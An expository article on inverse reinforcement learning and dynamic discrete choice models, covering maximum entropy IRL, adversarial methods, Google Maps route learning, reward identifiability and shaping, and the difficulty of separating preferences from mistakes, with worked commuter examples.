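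In 1993 the economists Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller found a way to avoid most of the computation. With enough data, an analyst can estimate the choice probabilities directly from how often people take each action. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the analyst can then calculate the discounted total of each feature that follows from each action, and needs to do this only once. Finding the weights is then not much harder than in the toll example, but the estimates are noisier because errors in the observed frequencies carry over into the weights. Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship learning used the same kind of discounted totals in 2004.

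### From margins to maximum entropy

Computer scientists began with methods that did not allow for noise in the demonstrations. In 2006, Nathan Ratliff and colleagues refined Ng and Russell's widest-margin rule by requiring a larger margin over policies that differ more from the expert's. According to Rawat and Rust, Brian Ziebart and colleagues objected that such methods treat the demonstration as clearly the best behaviour under a single reward. Real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes poor, and the expert usually cares about something the features leave out.

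Abbeel and Ng's feature matching requires less of the learner, which only has to reproduce the expert's feature totals on average, but many policies do that. If an expert's journeys average twenty minutes, a learner can match her by always taking a twenty-minute road, or by tossing a coin to choose between a ten-minute road and a thirty-minute one.

In 2008 Ziebart and colleagues proposed choosing the most random policy among those that match the data. Randomness here means entropy, $H(q) = -\sum_a q_a \ln q_a$, which is zero when one option is certain and largest when all are equally likely. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) justifies this choice on the grounds that the distribution with the most entropy assumes as little as possible beyond what the data require.

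Maximising entropy leads back to the logit rule. To hold the feature totals at the expert's level, one attaches a price to each total, and these prices act as the reward weights. For a single choice, let $x_a$ be the weighted features of option $a$. The task is then to choose probabilities $q_a$ that maximise $\sum_a q_a x_a + H(q)$ while adding up to 1. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$x_a - \ln q_a - 1 - \eta = 0,$$

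where $\eta$ is the price attached to the requirement that the probabilities add up. So $q_a$ is proportional to $e^{x_a}$, which is the logit rule with a noise scale of 1. On a road map, where each turn has a certain result, and without discounting, the probability of a whole route is likewise proportional to the exponential of its total reward.

The algorithm needs a map of what each action leads to and a list of features $f(s,a)$, such as minutes, tolls and left turns. The reward is $r_\theta(s,a) = \theta\cdot f(s,a)$, with one weight in $\theta$ for each feature.

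1. Average the discounted feature totals over the observed journeys. Call the result $\mu_D$.
2. Guess the weights $\theta$.
3. Work backwards from the destination, solving the soft Bellman equation to get $Q$ and the policy $\pi_\theta$.
4. Work forwards from the starting points, computing how often a traveller who followed $\pi_\theta$ would take each action in each state. This gives the feature totals that the model predicts.
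5. Move the weights a small step along the gradient of the log-likelihood,
$$\nabla_\theta = \mu_D - E_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \beta^t f(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$
and return to step 3 until the two terms match.

The gradient is the observed feature totals minus the predicted ones. If real drivers pay more in tolls than predicted, the learned reward penalises tolls too heavily, and the gradient step reduces the penalty.

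If 100 drivers face each toll in the toll example, they make 140 trips on the toll road in total, saving 1,400 minutes and paying 340 pounds. The first step starts from a guess of $w_t = 0.3$ and $w_m = 1$. Under these weights 73% pay at 2 pounds and 50% at 3 pounds, so the model's drivers save 1,231 minutes and pay 296 pounds. They save 169 minutes less than the real drivers, so the weight on time should rise, and they pay 44 pounds less, so the weight on money should fall. With a step size of 0.0001, the weights become 0.317 and 0.996, and the predicted shares rise to 76% and 55%. Further steps lead to 80% and 60%, and to the weights that the two equations gave directly. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the problem is convex, so small enough steps can't get stuck at a false optimum.

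Maximum entropy and Bayesian IRL can assign different probabilities to routes with equal reward. Suppose the left road at a fork leads straight home, while the right road leads to a second fork from which two roads lead home, and all three routes have the same total reward. Under maximum entropy IRL, each route gets a third of the traffic, so two thirds of drivers turn right. Under Bayesian IRL, a driver compares only the best route on each side, and since these are equal, half of drivers turn right. The single route on the left then gets as much traffic as the two on the right combined, which Rawat and Rust describe as a bias towards paths with fewer branches.

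Whether it is a bias depends on how much the routes overlap. If the two right-hand routes share all but the last hundred metres, the second hardly counts as a new option, and two thirds is too high. Tran and colleagues describe extensions of the logit rule that account for this overlap.

### One model, two readings of the noise

Rawat and Rust compare the two traditions in their survey and find that maximum entropy IRL has the same choice probabilities and soft Bellman equation as the model of Zurcher's buses. This is true of the version Ziebart and colleagues published in 2010. Their 2008 version counted randomness in the world as well as in the traveller's choices, so it favoured risky actions whenever outcomes were uncertain. The two versions are equivalent on a road map where outcomes are certain.

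Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, gives a short proof that the economists' model and maximum entropy IRL are equivalent. The economists' decision maker maximises reward plus hidden influences, while the decision maker in maximum entropy IRL maximises reward plus $\sigma$ times the entropy of her policy. Both problems have the value $\sigma \ln \sum_a \exp\{Q(s,a)/\sigma\}$ in each state, so they lead to the same soft Bellman equation. That equation has only one solution, so the two decision makers have the same $Q$ and behave alike.

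For example, suppose that two actions have $Q$ values of 1 and 0 and that the scale is 1. Both decision makers take the better action 73% of the time, and both expect a value of $\ln(e+1)$, or 1.31. The average $Q$ value of their choices accounts for 0.73 of this. The other 0.58 is the entropy of the 73–27 split, which in the economists' account is the average benefit of being able to respond to the hidden influences.

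The equivalence requires the hidden influences to have the right distribution and to be independent from one month to the next. No record of states and actions can then show which account is true, but the accounts imply different benefits and harms from a change. Suppose two roads are equally good on average and the council closes one. In the toll example, the noise scale $\sigma$ was about 1 pound. On the economists' reading, drivers lose $\sigma \ln 2$, about 70 pence, per trip because the closed road was sometimes better for reasons the council couldn't see. If the noise is error, the closure costs drivers nothing. If drivers value randomness itself, they also lose about 70 pence per trip, because they can no longer vary their choice of road.

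Rawat and Rust see no obvious reason why people would care about the entropy of their own behaviour. They mention one defence, in which entropy represents the effort of finding out which option is better, but that result covers only one-off choices. The objection hardly applies to robots, because their designers may want them to keep trying different actions while they learn.

### Neural networks and adversaries

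A weighted sum of features can't express a dislike of hills that applies only in the rain, unless someone lists "hills in the rain" as a feature. Wulfmeier, Ondruska and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the sum with a neural network and kept most of the algorithm the same. The difference between observed and predicted visits to each state shows where the reward is too low or too high, and backpropagation uses that difference to adjust the network's weights.

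Steps 3 and 4 still require the analyst to list every state and know where each action leads, which is impossible for a robot arm with continuous joint angles. Guided cost learning, from 2016, estimates the predicted totals from sampled movements, weighting the samples to correct for the imperfect policy that produced them. It also improves the policy only a little after each change in the reward, whereas Rust solved the whole planning problem every time.

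Adversarial methods make the comparison by training a classifier and the learner against each other. In generative adversarial imitation learning, which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016, the classifier estimates the probability that a given state and action came from the expert. The learner gets more reward when the classifier rates its behaviour as likely to be the expert's, and training alternates between the two. The learner has to try actions in the environment, but the method doesn't need transition probabilities to be specified.

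The best possible classifier outputs

$$D(s,a) = \frac{d_E(s,a)}{d_E(s,a) + d_\pi(s,a)},$$

where $d_E$ and $d_\pi$ measure how often the expert and the learner take that action in that state. Once the learner matches the expert, this is one half everywhere. The method then has a good policy but no useful reward to go with it.

Justin Fu and colleagues (2018) tried to recover the reward by splitting the classifier's score into one part for the reward and another for the value of the state an action leads to. They tested this on a simulated four-legged ant by disabling two of its legs. The policy from Ho and Ermon's method failed completely, but an ant retrained on Fu and colleagues' reward learned to crawl. They proved that their method finds the true reward, up to a constant, only for deterministic environments where the reward depends on the state alone. Rawat and Rust point out that economic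 problems rarely meet these conditions, since actions such as buying something usually have their own costs.

### Route preferences in Google Maps

For years most applications were small. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) used 13,551 taxi journeys in Porto for training, with 292,604 road segments as states. Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, used about 200 million states and 110 million training journeys. They divided the world into regions and trained a separate reward for each, which took the equivalent of 1.4 years on a single graphics processor.

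Learning a reward was more practical for Google than copying drivers' turns, because a policy that copied them would have to specify what to do at every junction for every possible destination. A reward needs only one score for each road segment, whatever the destination. Google can compute and store the scores in advance, then find the best route with a fast search when someone asks for directions.

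Training is harder, because every correction to the reward requires new plans. Maximum margin methods need only the single best route, which a standard shortest-path search finds quickly, but they handle noisy drivers poorly. Maximum entropy handles them better but has to consider all possible routes. Barnes and colleagues combined the two in a method that uses the logit rule with full planning for the first $H$ steps away from the driver's actual route, then assumes the best route to the destination. Setting $H$ to 0 gives a maximum margin method, 1 gives Bayesian IRL, and infinity gives maximum entropy. A horizon of 10 was the most accurate and trained 70% faster than maximum entropy. Barnes and colleagues suggest that drivers may plan like this too, considering many options nearby and only a rough route beyond.

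The gain was mostly in speed. The table shows how often each method's best route exactly matched the driver's, in nine test areas.

| Method | Weighted features | A weight for every road segment | Segment weights plus neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin | 42.4% | 48.5% | 46.8% |
| Bayesian IRL | 45.2% | 49.0% | 49.9% |
| Maximum entropy | 45.2% | 49.2% | 50.1% |
| Combined method | 45.5% | 49.3% | 50.3% |

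The combined method beat maximum entropy by at most 0.3 percentage points. Barnes and colleagues call their best model's lead over the next-best method statistically significant, but they set a lenient threshold, a p-value of 0.122. Using a richer reward, with a separate weight for each road segment, made a larger difference, adding about 4 points or more with every method. These weights account for nearly all of the 360 million parameters.

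Some of those weights aren't preferences in the ordinary sense. In Nottingham, the map listed a road as private because it has a gate, though the gate is never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, and the model learned a large bonus for the gated segment. The bonus improves the directions, but it doesn't show that drivers prefer roads with gates.

The headline improvement of 16–24% is a relative increase in exact matches over a baseline that chose the fastest route, with hand-tuned penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads. Worldwide, the share of exact matches for driving rose from 42.8% to 49.6% (about 16%). For mopeds and scooters, it rose from 44.8% to 55.6% (about 24%), measured only in the test areas because there was no worldwide data. A route that differs by even one side street does not count as an exact match. On a measure of overlap between the predicted and actual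 routes, driving improved from 69.1% to 72.1%.

None of these figures measures time saved or whether drivers were happier with their routes. The journeys also came from people who were navigating with the app, so their choices were partly a response to the routes it had suggested.

### Newer applications

In August 2026, Rawat and Rust still knew of no larger published application. Newer applications mostly extend the method to other kinds of choice. Researchers have inferred rewards for whole days of activities from phone records and travel surveys, including one in Singapore. Tran and colleagues find good evidence that such models can plan across large networks and generate realistic schedules. They find much less evidence that the rewards carry over to another city, or that they predict what happens after a real intervention such as a new toll.

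Peter Lee and colleagues (2026) applied Fu and colleagues' method to people reading serialised fiction, who decide after each episode whether to continue. The state includes the text of the chapter, and the reward for stopping is fixed at zero, which gives the other rewards a reference point. According to Rawat and Rust, a model fitted only to a control group accurately predicted how a treatment group changed its behaviour in a field experiment. The model also suggests that readers willing to pay a lot can buy more when the weaker episodes are free, because they keep reading until the story improves.

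## What can behaviour never settle about the reward?

Choices show how much better one action is than another in the same state, counting everything that follows. Under the logit rule,

$$\sigma \ln\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(a'\mid s)} = Q(s,a) - Q(s,a').$$

As Rawat and Rust point out, choice probabilities give only the differences in $Q$ between actions in a state. Raising every $Q$ in that state by 5 would leave the probabilities unchanged. The probabilities also don't show how much of a difference is immediate reward and how much is the value of what comes later. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of someone who moves from A to B. She may like B or dislike A, and the move looks the same either way.

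### Three rewards for one commuter

Suppose a commuter is either at Home or at Work, and her discount factor is 0.9. In each place she can stay or go to the other. The table gives her true rewards and two other sets of rewards that produce the same behaviour.

| Action | True reward | Shaped reward | Log of her policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel to Work | −1 | 8 | −0.50 |
| Stay Home | 0 | 0 | −0.93 |
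| Stay at Work | 1 | 0 | −0.08 |
| Return Home | 0 | −10 | −2.51 |

With a noise scale of 1, a person with any of these rewards leaves Home 60% of the time and, once at Work, stays there 92% of the time. But the real commuter dislikes the journey and likes being at Work, while someone with the shaped rewards loves the journey, gets nothing from being at Work and hates leaving it.

To get the shaped rewards, pick any number $h(s)$ for each state and compute

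$$r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta \sum_{s'} p(s'\mid s,a)\,h(s') - h(s).$$

With $h(\text{Work})=10$ and $h(\text{Home})=0$, the reward for travelling to Work becomes $-1 + 0.9\times 10 - 0 = 8$ and the reward for returning becomes $0 + 0 - 10 = -10$. The change works like a loan in which the commuter receives 9 when she travels to Work and repays 10 in the next period, whatever she does then. Ten in the next period is worth 9 now, so the loan gives her no reason to change her plans. If she stays at Work, she repays 10 and borrows another 9, so her true reward of 1 becomes 0.

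Computer scientists call this potential-based reward shaping, a term from a 1999 paper by Andrew Ng and colleagues. Kang gives a short proof that it never changes behaviour. Subtracting $h(s)$ from every $Q$ in state $s$ also lowers the value of the state by $h(s)$. When we substitute these values into the soft Bellman equation with the shaped reward, the terms in $h$ cancel. The equation has only one solution, so these are the correct $Q$ values for the shaped reward. Their differences within each state, and therefore the choice probabilities, are unchanged.

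Under the logit rule, no other rewards fit. The economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved essentially this in 2002, and Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved it for the maximum entropy model. They showed that an analyst can assign any value to each state, and exactly one reward function will produce both those values and the observed policy. In Rust's bus model, for example, 90 mileage intervals and two decisions give 180 rewards to determine, but the records reveal only 90 replacement probabilities. That leaves 90 numbers free, one for each interval. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, where the rewards for actions the person never takes are also free.

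Rawat and Rust's log-policy reward, in the last column of the table, comes from giving every state a value of zero. It fits because the value of a state is the logarithm of the summed exponentials. Here the exponentials are the action probabilities, which sum to 1, so the value is $\ln 1 = 0$. No state is better than any other, so a person with this reward has no reason to plan ahead.

Setting $h$ to the same number everywhere raises or lowers all the rewards by the same amount. Behaviour therefore can't show whether the commuter enjoys her life or is only choosing the least bad option. Tran and colleagues note that a constant matters when people can change how long the process lasts. If a trip ends on arrival, for example, adding a penalty for every step makes short routes more attractive.

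If the analyst also has to infer the discount factor and the outcomes the commuter expects from each action, many more combinations of reward, discount factor and expectations fit the same behaviour. Tran and colleagues also warn that when the description of the state omits something that affects behaviour, the learned reward can treat its effect as a preference. If the commuter's partner sometimes takes the car and the records don't show it, she will seem to like staying at Home more than she does.

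### Closing the road

Suppose a landslide closes the road, so that setting out leaves the commuter at Home. With her true reward, she sets out 27% of the time, since doing so lowers her reward by 1 and gains her nothing. (Under the logit rule, the share is never zero.) An analyst using the log-policy reward would still predict 60%, and one using the shaped reward would predict more than 99.9%, because that reward gives her 8 each time she sets out and ends up at Home.

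The shaped reward fails because the 8 includes an advance of 9 for reaching Work, and she no longer reaches it. Rawat and Rust note that Ng and colleagues originally defined shaping on the state that actually follows, whereas the formula above averages over the states expected to follow. If the analyst had stored the reward in the original form, the advance would disappear when she failed to arrive, the trip would be worth −1 again, and the prediction would be right. But he could not have known this from behaviour on the open road, because every trip there ended at Work.

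Letting the reward depend on where an action leads makes the problem worse. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that the original behaviour then does not constrain the average reward of any action whose consequences have changed. The commuter had never set out and ended up at Home, so a reward of −1,000 or 1,000 for doing so fits her history equally well.

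### What it takes to settle the reward

Economists usually assume that they know the reward of one action in each state, called the anchor action. Suppose the analyst knows that staying at Home and returning Home are both worth 0. The commuter stays at Home 39.58% of the time, so

$$V(\text{Home}) = 0.9\,V(\text{Home}) - \ln 0.3958,$$

which gives 9.27. The same calculation for returning gives $V(\text{Work}) = 0.9 \times 9.27 - \ln 0.0814$, or 10.85. The reward for travelling to Work is then $9.27 + \ln 0.6042 - 0.9\times 10.85 = -1$, which is correct.

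The accuracy of the answer depends on the anchor. If the analyst assumes that returning has a reward of −1, which is the true reward of the trip out, he will estimate the reward of the trip out at −0.1. He will then predict that she sets out 48% of the time on the closed road, when the true figure is 27%. Kang calls the anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction, while Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". Kang is right that the anchor doesn't limit which behaviour the model can fit, but for the same reason no observation on the open road could reveal that the anchor is wrong. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows how to estimate quantities that depend on a normalised reward as precisely as the data allow. This reduces sampling error but doesn't correct the error from a wrong anchor.

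*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) picks the least-squares reward from the set that fits the behaviour. This convention at least makes clear what the method is estimating. For the commuter, the compatible reward with the smallest sum of squares is −0.48 for the trip out and −0.52 for the return. It splits the penalty for commuting between the two directions, although the true reward puts all of it on the trip out.

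The analyst can also restrict the form of the reward, as Rust did when he described 180 rewards with two parameters. If the commuter's reward is assumed to depend only on where she is, then going from Home to Work and staying at Work have the same advantage over the alternative, and she should choose them equally often. She chooses them 60% and 92% of the time, so the analyst can reject the assumption. An anchor lacks this benefit because the same data could never contradict it.

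Even where such a restriction holds, it may not be enough to identify the reward. Fu and colleagues' adversarial method relies on it, but Kang shows that even a perfectly trained version learns only the logarithm of the policy unless further conditions separate reward from future value. One of these conditions is that people's choices must link the states together. Suppose a worker's days always lead to nights and her nights to days, whatever she does. With a discount factor of 0.9, adding 9 to every daytime reward and subtracting 10 from every night-time reward changes none of her choices. Her behaviour can't show whether she prefers days or nights, because she never gets to choose between them.

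### Watching the same person elsewhere

The analyst can also use the landslide that made the predictions wrong to work out the reward, by watching what the commuter does after it. When the road is closed, she ends up at Home whether or not she sets out, so the log odds of setting out, −1, equal the difference in reward between setting out and staying. When the road is open, the log odds are 0.42. The extra 1.42 must come from the value of being at Work rather than Home, discounted by 0.9, so Work is worth 1.58 more than Home. This determines the reward up to an added constant. Cao and colleagues prove more generally that two environments are enough if they differ sufficiently, the person's rewards are the same in both, and the analyst knows where actions lead in each.

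The less the environments differ, the more an error in measuring behaviour distorts the estimated reward. Suppose that, instead of a landslide, ice turns back 1% of trips. The analyst then has to infer the value of Work from her reaction to a 1% change, which means dividing by $0.9\times 0.01$. An error of 0.01 in the log odds becomes an error of 1.1 in a quantity whose true size is about 1.6. Measuring the log odds at Home with a standard error of 0.01 takes about 42,000 mornings. Cao and colleagues point out more generally that the equations can have a unique solution and still be too unstable to use.

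*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives an easily checked condition that holds exactly when behaviour in a given set of environments determines the reward up to a constant. According to *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), if the analyst can design the environments, the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. This result assumes that the analyst can put the subject in any environment, which is realistic for a simulated robot but rarely for a commuter.

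Observing people who look different distances ahead can help identify the reward, as observing different environments can. A colleague with the commuter's rewards who ignored the future entirely would set out 27% of the time even on the open road, which would reveal that the trip itself is worth −1. This inference assumes that the two share a reward and that the analyst knows both discount factors. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) study experts whose discount factors are unknown, so more rewards fit their behaviour. Their algorithms find a shared reward and individual discount factors that reproduce everyone's behaviour, but these need not be the true ones. Earlier theorems are also limited, according to *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024), because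 they assume exponential discounting, with the same proportional reduction at every step.

A deadline lets us observe one person's choices over several horizons. If the commuter's job is about to end, she sets out 27% of the time when she has one decision left, 48% with two and 56% with three, approaching 60% as the number of decisions left grows. In this example, the rates for the last two decisions are enough to determine her rewards up to a constant. Cao and colleagues give the general conditions for this, which include a reward that stays the same over time and a known payoff at the end.

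If a person's rewards can change from day to day, each day adds a new set of free parameters. Shehab and colleagues therefore look for the explanation with the fewest changes. Their algorithm starts from the last period and works backwards, keeping one reward for as long as it can explain the behaviour and then starting another. They prove that this finds the minimum number of changes, but the history with the fewest changes may not be the true one. They tested the algorithm on small simulated grids.

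Choices under uncertainty help too. Suppose the commuter chooses without noise and always goes to Work when the road is open. This shows only that being at Work rather than at Home is worth at least 1.11 times the cost of the trip. Now suppose that on some mornings she hears a forecast of the chance that the road will be closed. If she sets out when the chance is below 44% and stays at Home when it is higher, being at Work is worth exactly twice the cost of the trip. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, show that an observer has to see decisions arbitrarily close to such a switching point to recover a person's preferences exactly. However, people probably find these decisions the hardest.

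### Which uses survive the ambiguity

An analyst who can't use any of these remedies may not need them. Skalse and colleagues propose that ambiguity is harmless for a given use if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result. They worked out which rewards can't be told apart with each kind of data, assuming unlimited data from one environment. In the table, a "history" is a whole course of events from a starting state, and a "fragment" is any part of one.

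| Data | Changes to the reward that the data can't detect |
|---|---|
| Actions of someone who always chooses the best | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
| Actions under the logit rule | Shaping |
| Comparisons of histories, with logit noise | Shaping with the same $h$ in every starting state |
| Comparisons of histories, without noise | At least the above, and multiplying all rewards by a positive number |
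| Choices between gambles over histories | Shaping with the same $h$ in every starting state, and multiplying all rewards by a positive number |
| Comparisons of fragments, with logit noise | None, for moves that are possible |

None of these data reveal the rewards of moves that can't happen, either. When the reward depends on where an action leads, the first two rows reveal only the average reward over the possible results.

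Suppose someone always starts at Home and compares whole histories. Going to Work and staying there totals $-1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \cdots = 8$ with the true rewards and $8 + 0 + 0 + \cdots = 8$ with the shaped ones, so her comparisons can't distinguish the two sets of rewards. Comparing a single trip to Work with a single period at Home does distinguish them, because the trip is worse with the true rewards and better with the shaped ones. Noisy comparisons reveal more than perfect ones, since the rate of mistakes shows how close two options are. Skalse and colleagues caution that this depends heavily on the noise having exactly the logit form.

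Nearly every kind of data in the table is enough to find the best policy in the same environment. The exception is comparisons without noise, which only rank the options. Knowing that someone prefers arriving early to arriving on time, and on time to late, doesn't show whether she would risk being late for a chance of being early.

Some predictions about new circumstances are also the same for every reward that fits past behaviour. Suppose the commuter's employer adds 1 to her reward for each trip to Work. Under every such reward, she then sets out 67% of the time, up from 60%. The subsidy adds the same known amount to all of them and doesn't change the road, so the shaped reward plus 1 is still a shaped version of the true reward plus 1. Predictions about removing an option agree for the same reason, as long as the remaining actions lead where they used to. Halving the trip's reward gives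 conflicting predictions, because a reward of −1 becomes −0.5, which makes her travel more, while a reward of 8 becomes 4, which makes her travel less.

Similarly, the commuter's behaviour determines some of her benefits but not others. She is 1.6 better off at Work than at Home under the true rewards and 8.4 worse off under the shaped ones, and her behaviour can't show which is right. But if she starts at Home, the subsidy is worth 1.67 to her under all the rewards, because $h$ cancels when we subtract her value before the change from her value after it.

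In *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021) give a general framework for working out which predictions about changes in payoffs or available options can be determined from data. In a 2016 version of the paper, they describe the conditions as easy to check. Using models of firms entering and leaving a market and of farmers' land use, they found that the data determine some predictions but not others. An economist can therefore check whether a forecast depends on an anchor before arguing about whether the anchor is right.

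When several rewards fit the observed behaviour but give different predictions, an analyst can report the whole range of those predictions. *Partial Identification and Inference for Dynamic Models and Counterfactuals*, by Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, derives the tightest possible bounds on behaviour and welfare, and ways to allow for sampling error. Suppose the analyst knows only that staying at Home is worth 0 to the commuter and that the trip lowers her reward by between 0 and 2. He can then predict that she will set out between 12% and 50% of the time on the closed road. This range includes the true figure of 27% and excludes the predictions from both false rewards in the first table.

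## Can what people want be separated from the mistakes they make?

The methods described so far assume a known rule, usually the logit rule, for how people turn what they want into what they do. Suppose a woman every evening sets her alarm for 6 a.m. so that she can run before work, then every morning switches it off and sleeps another hour. She may want to run but give in to a warm bed, or she may want the sleep and misjudge each evening how she will feel at 6. An assistant built on the first explanation would put the alarm on the far side of the room, and one built on the second would stop setting it. Both explanations fit what she does, so watching her for another year wouldn't help to choose between them.

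In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano posed the problem without practical obstacles. He imagined an analyst with unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The analyst must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano considered even this problem wide open.

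The lookup table already predicts her perfectly, so the analyst can't use accuracy to improve on it. A machine that copied the table would set the alarm and switch it off, just as she does. To do better than her, it would need a model of her mistakes to determine which entries to change. Christiano therefore calls the error model "the main affair". He thinks simple error models are good enough in narrow domains such as driving, where people are roughly rational, but probably not for designing a city or running a company. He also thinks cognitive science may show that the question wasn't well defined.

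### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, formalized this worry as a theorem. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which includes all her skill and biases and turns any reward function into a policy. They assume the analyst knows her policy $\pi$ exactly, and call a pair $(p,R)$ compatible with it if $p(R)=\pi$.

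The theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce $\pi$. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward at all. Here are five compatible pairs for the woman with the alarm:

| Planner | Reward | Implication |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect: takes the action with the highest reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She makes no mistakes |
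| Perverse: takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Everything she does is a mistake |
| Indifferent: does what she does, whatever the reward | 0 for everything | She wants nothing |
| Gives in to comfort in the morning | Running is worth more than sleep | Her mornings are mistakes |
| Too hopeful in the evening | Sleep is worth more than running | Her evenings are mistakes |

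Armstrong and Mindermann call the first three pairs degenerate. An assistant that used the perfect planner would copy her, as a website does when it treats every click as a preference. One that used the perverse planner would do anything except what she does.

An analyst can often resolve the reward-shaping ambiguity from the previous section by watching the same person in other environments. This doesn't separate what she wants from the mistakes she makes, because an indifferent planner can also produce whatever she does there.

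It can also cause large losses. Suppose that under some reward the best plan is worth 10 and the worst is worth 0. A plan worth 4 falls short of the best by 6. Under the opposite reward, it falls short by 4. For any plan, these two losses add up to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or more. Whatever an assistant does, its loss is therefore at least half of the largest possible loss under some reward compatible with the person's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann take this bound from work by Tom Everitt and colleagues.

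### Is the plausible explanation the simplest?

Scientists usually deal with absurd explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. Their argument has four steps:

1. Adding a short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", turns a program for any compatible pair into a program for $\pi$. So no compatible pair is much simpler than $\pi$ itself.
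2. Adding a different short instruction, such as "give a reward of 1 for whatever $\pi$ does", turns a program for $\pi$ into a program for a degenerate pair.
3. The degenerate pairs are therefore within a small number of bits, $c$, of the simplest compatible pair.
4. Define $-p$ as the planner that does with $R$ what $p$ does with $-R$. Then $(-p,-R)$ produces the same behaviour as $(p,R)$, and its program is about as long. So every plausible pair has a twin with the opposite reward.

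The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the plausible pair is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that the short instructions be short in whatever language is chosen. This requirement seems fair, since finding the action with the highest reward takes only a few lines in any ordinary language.

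A bigger weakness is that explanations "within $c$ bits" of each other can still differ greatly in probability, because the usual simplicity prior halves the probability of an explanation for every extra bit. If $c$ is 20 and the plausible pair is the simplest, the prior could favour it over a degenerate pair by a million to one. To show that simplicity favours the degenerate pairs, Armstrong and Mindermann also need the plausible pair to be much more complex than the degenerate ones, which they only conjecture.

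They argue for the conjecture partly by pointing to how detailed human biases are. For example, irrelevant numbers change what people will pay, and seem to do so more for chocolate than for wine. But that detail is already in the behaviour, so the degenerate pairs have to contain it too. Their better argument is that people disagree about what counts as irrational, and sometimes change their minds when they hear the other side, so picking out one decomposition takes information that isn't in the behaviour. This is true of any particular decomposition, but if many are reasonable, one of them may be fairly simple.

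The twin with the opposite reward is a problem even if the conjecture is false. A program that searches for the lowest score needn't be longer than one that searches for the highest, so simplicity gives no principled reason to prefer "she likes running and is fairly good at getting what she likes" to "she hates running and is fairly good at getting what she hates". Armstrong and Mindermann also show that penalising slow programs as well as long ones doesn't make the approach work.

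They conclude that the analyst needs "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about rewards or rationality that no observation could supply. People must share many of these, since they often agree about who is being irrational. Some are easy to accept, such as the assumption that people get what they want more often than what they hate. This rules out the perverse planner, but it doesn't show whether the woman's mistake is in the evening or the morning.

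### Counting only the choices that people never reverse

*Debiasing or regularisation?*, a paper on the idea of "true preference", calls a similar difficulty one of the biggest problems in behavioural economics. Economists used to judge policies by the preferences people revealed through their choices, but experiments then showed that those preferences were often inconsistent.

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, define welfare by choice and don't try to find out what lies behind it. They divide each situation into a set of options $X$ and an "ancillary condition" $d$, a feature that may affect the choice but shouldn't affect how anyone evaluates the result. Examples are the time of choosing and which option is the default. Let $C(X,d)$ be the options a person is willing to choose. Then $x$ is better than $y$, written $x\,P^*\,y$, if she never chooses $y$ when $x$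 is available:

$$x\,P^*\,y \iff y\notin C(X,d)\ \text{ for every } (X,d) \text{ with } x,y\in X.$$

This relation can't be circular. Suppose it ranked apples above bananas, bananas above pears and pears above apples. Someone offered all three has to choose one, say the banana. She has then chosen a banana when an apple was available, so the relation can't rank apples above bananas. (The fruit buyer whose purchases did form a circle could never afford all three.) The proof requires the economist to know, or be able to predict, what the person would choose from every finite set of options.

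Suppose the most a man will pay for a bottle of wine varies between 10 and 20 dollars, depending on what number someone mentions first. Under Bernheim and Rangel's criterion, buying it for 8 dollars makes him better off and buying it for 25 makes him worse off. At 15 dollars, the criterion gives no answer. As the irrelevant number affects him less, the range of prices without an answer shrinks and the criterion approaches that of standard economics.

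Bernheim and Rangel prove that $P^*$ never overrules a choice, and that any other relation with this property ranks fewer pairs of options. In the evening the woman with the alarm chooses running, and in the morning she chooses sleep, so $P^*$ ranks neither above the other. An economist could rank them by ignoring one of the two choices. Some people would ignore the morning choice because she is giving in to temptation, and others would ignore the evening choice because she can't properly appreciate an hour's sleep in advance. Bernheim and Rangel write that "choice patterns alone cannot resolve that controversy".

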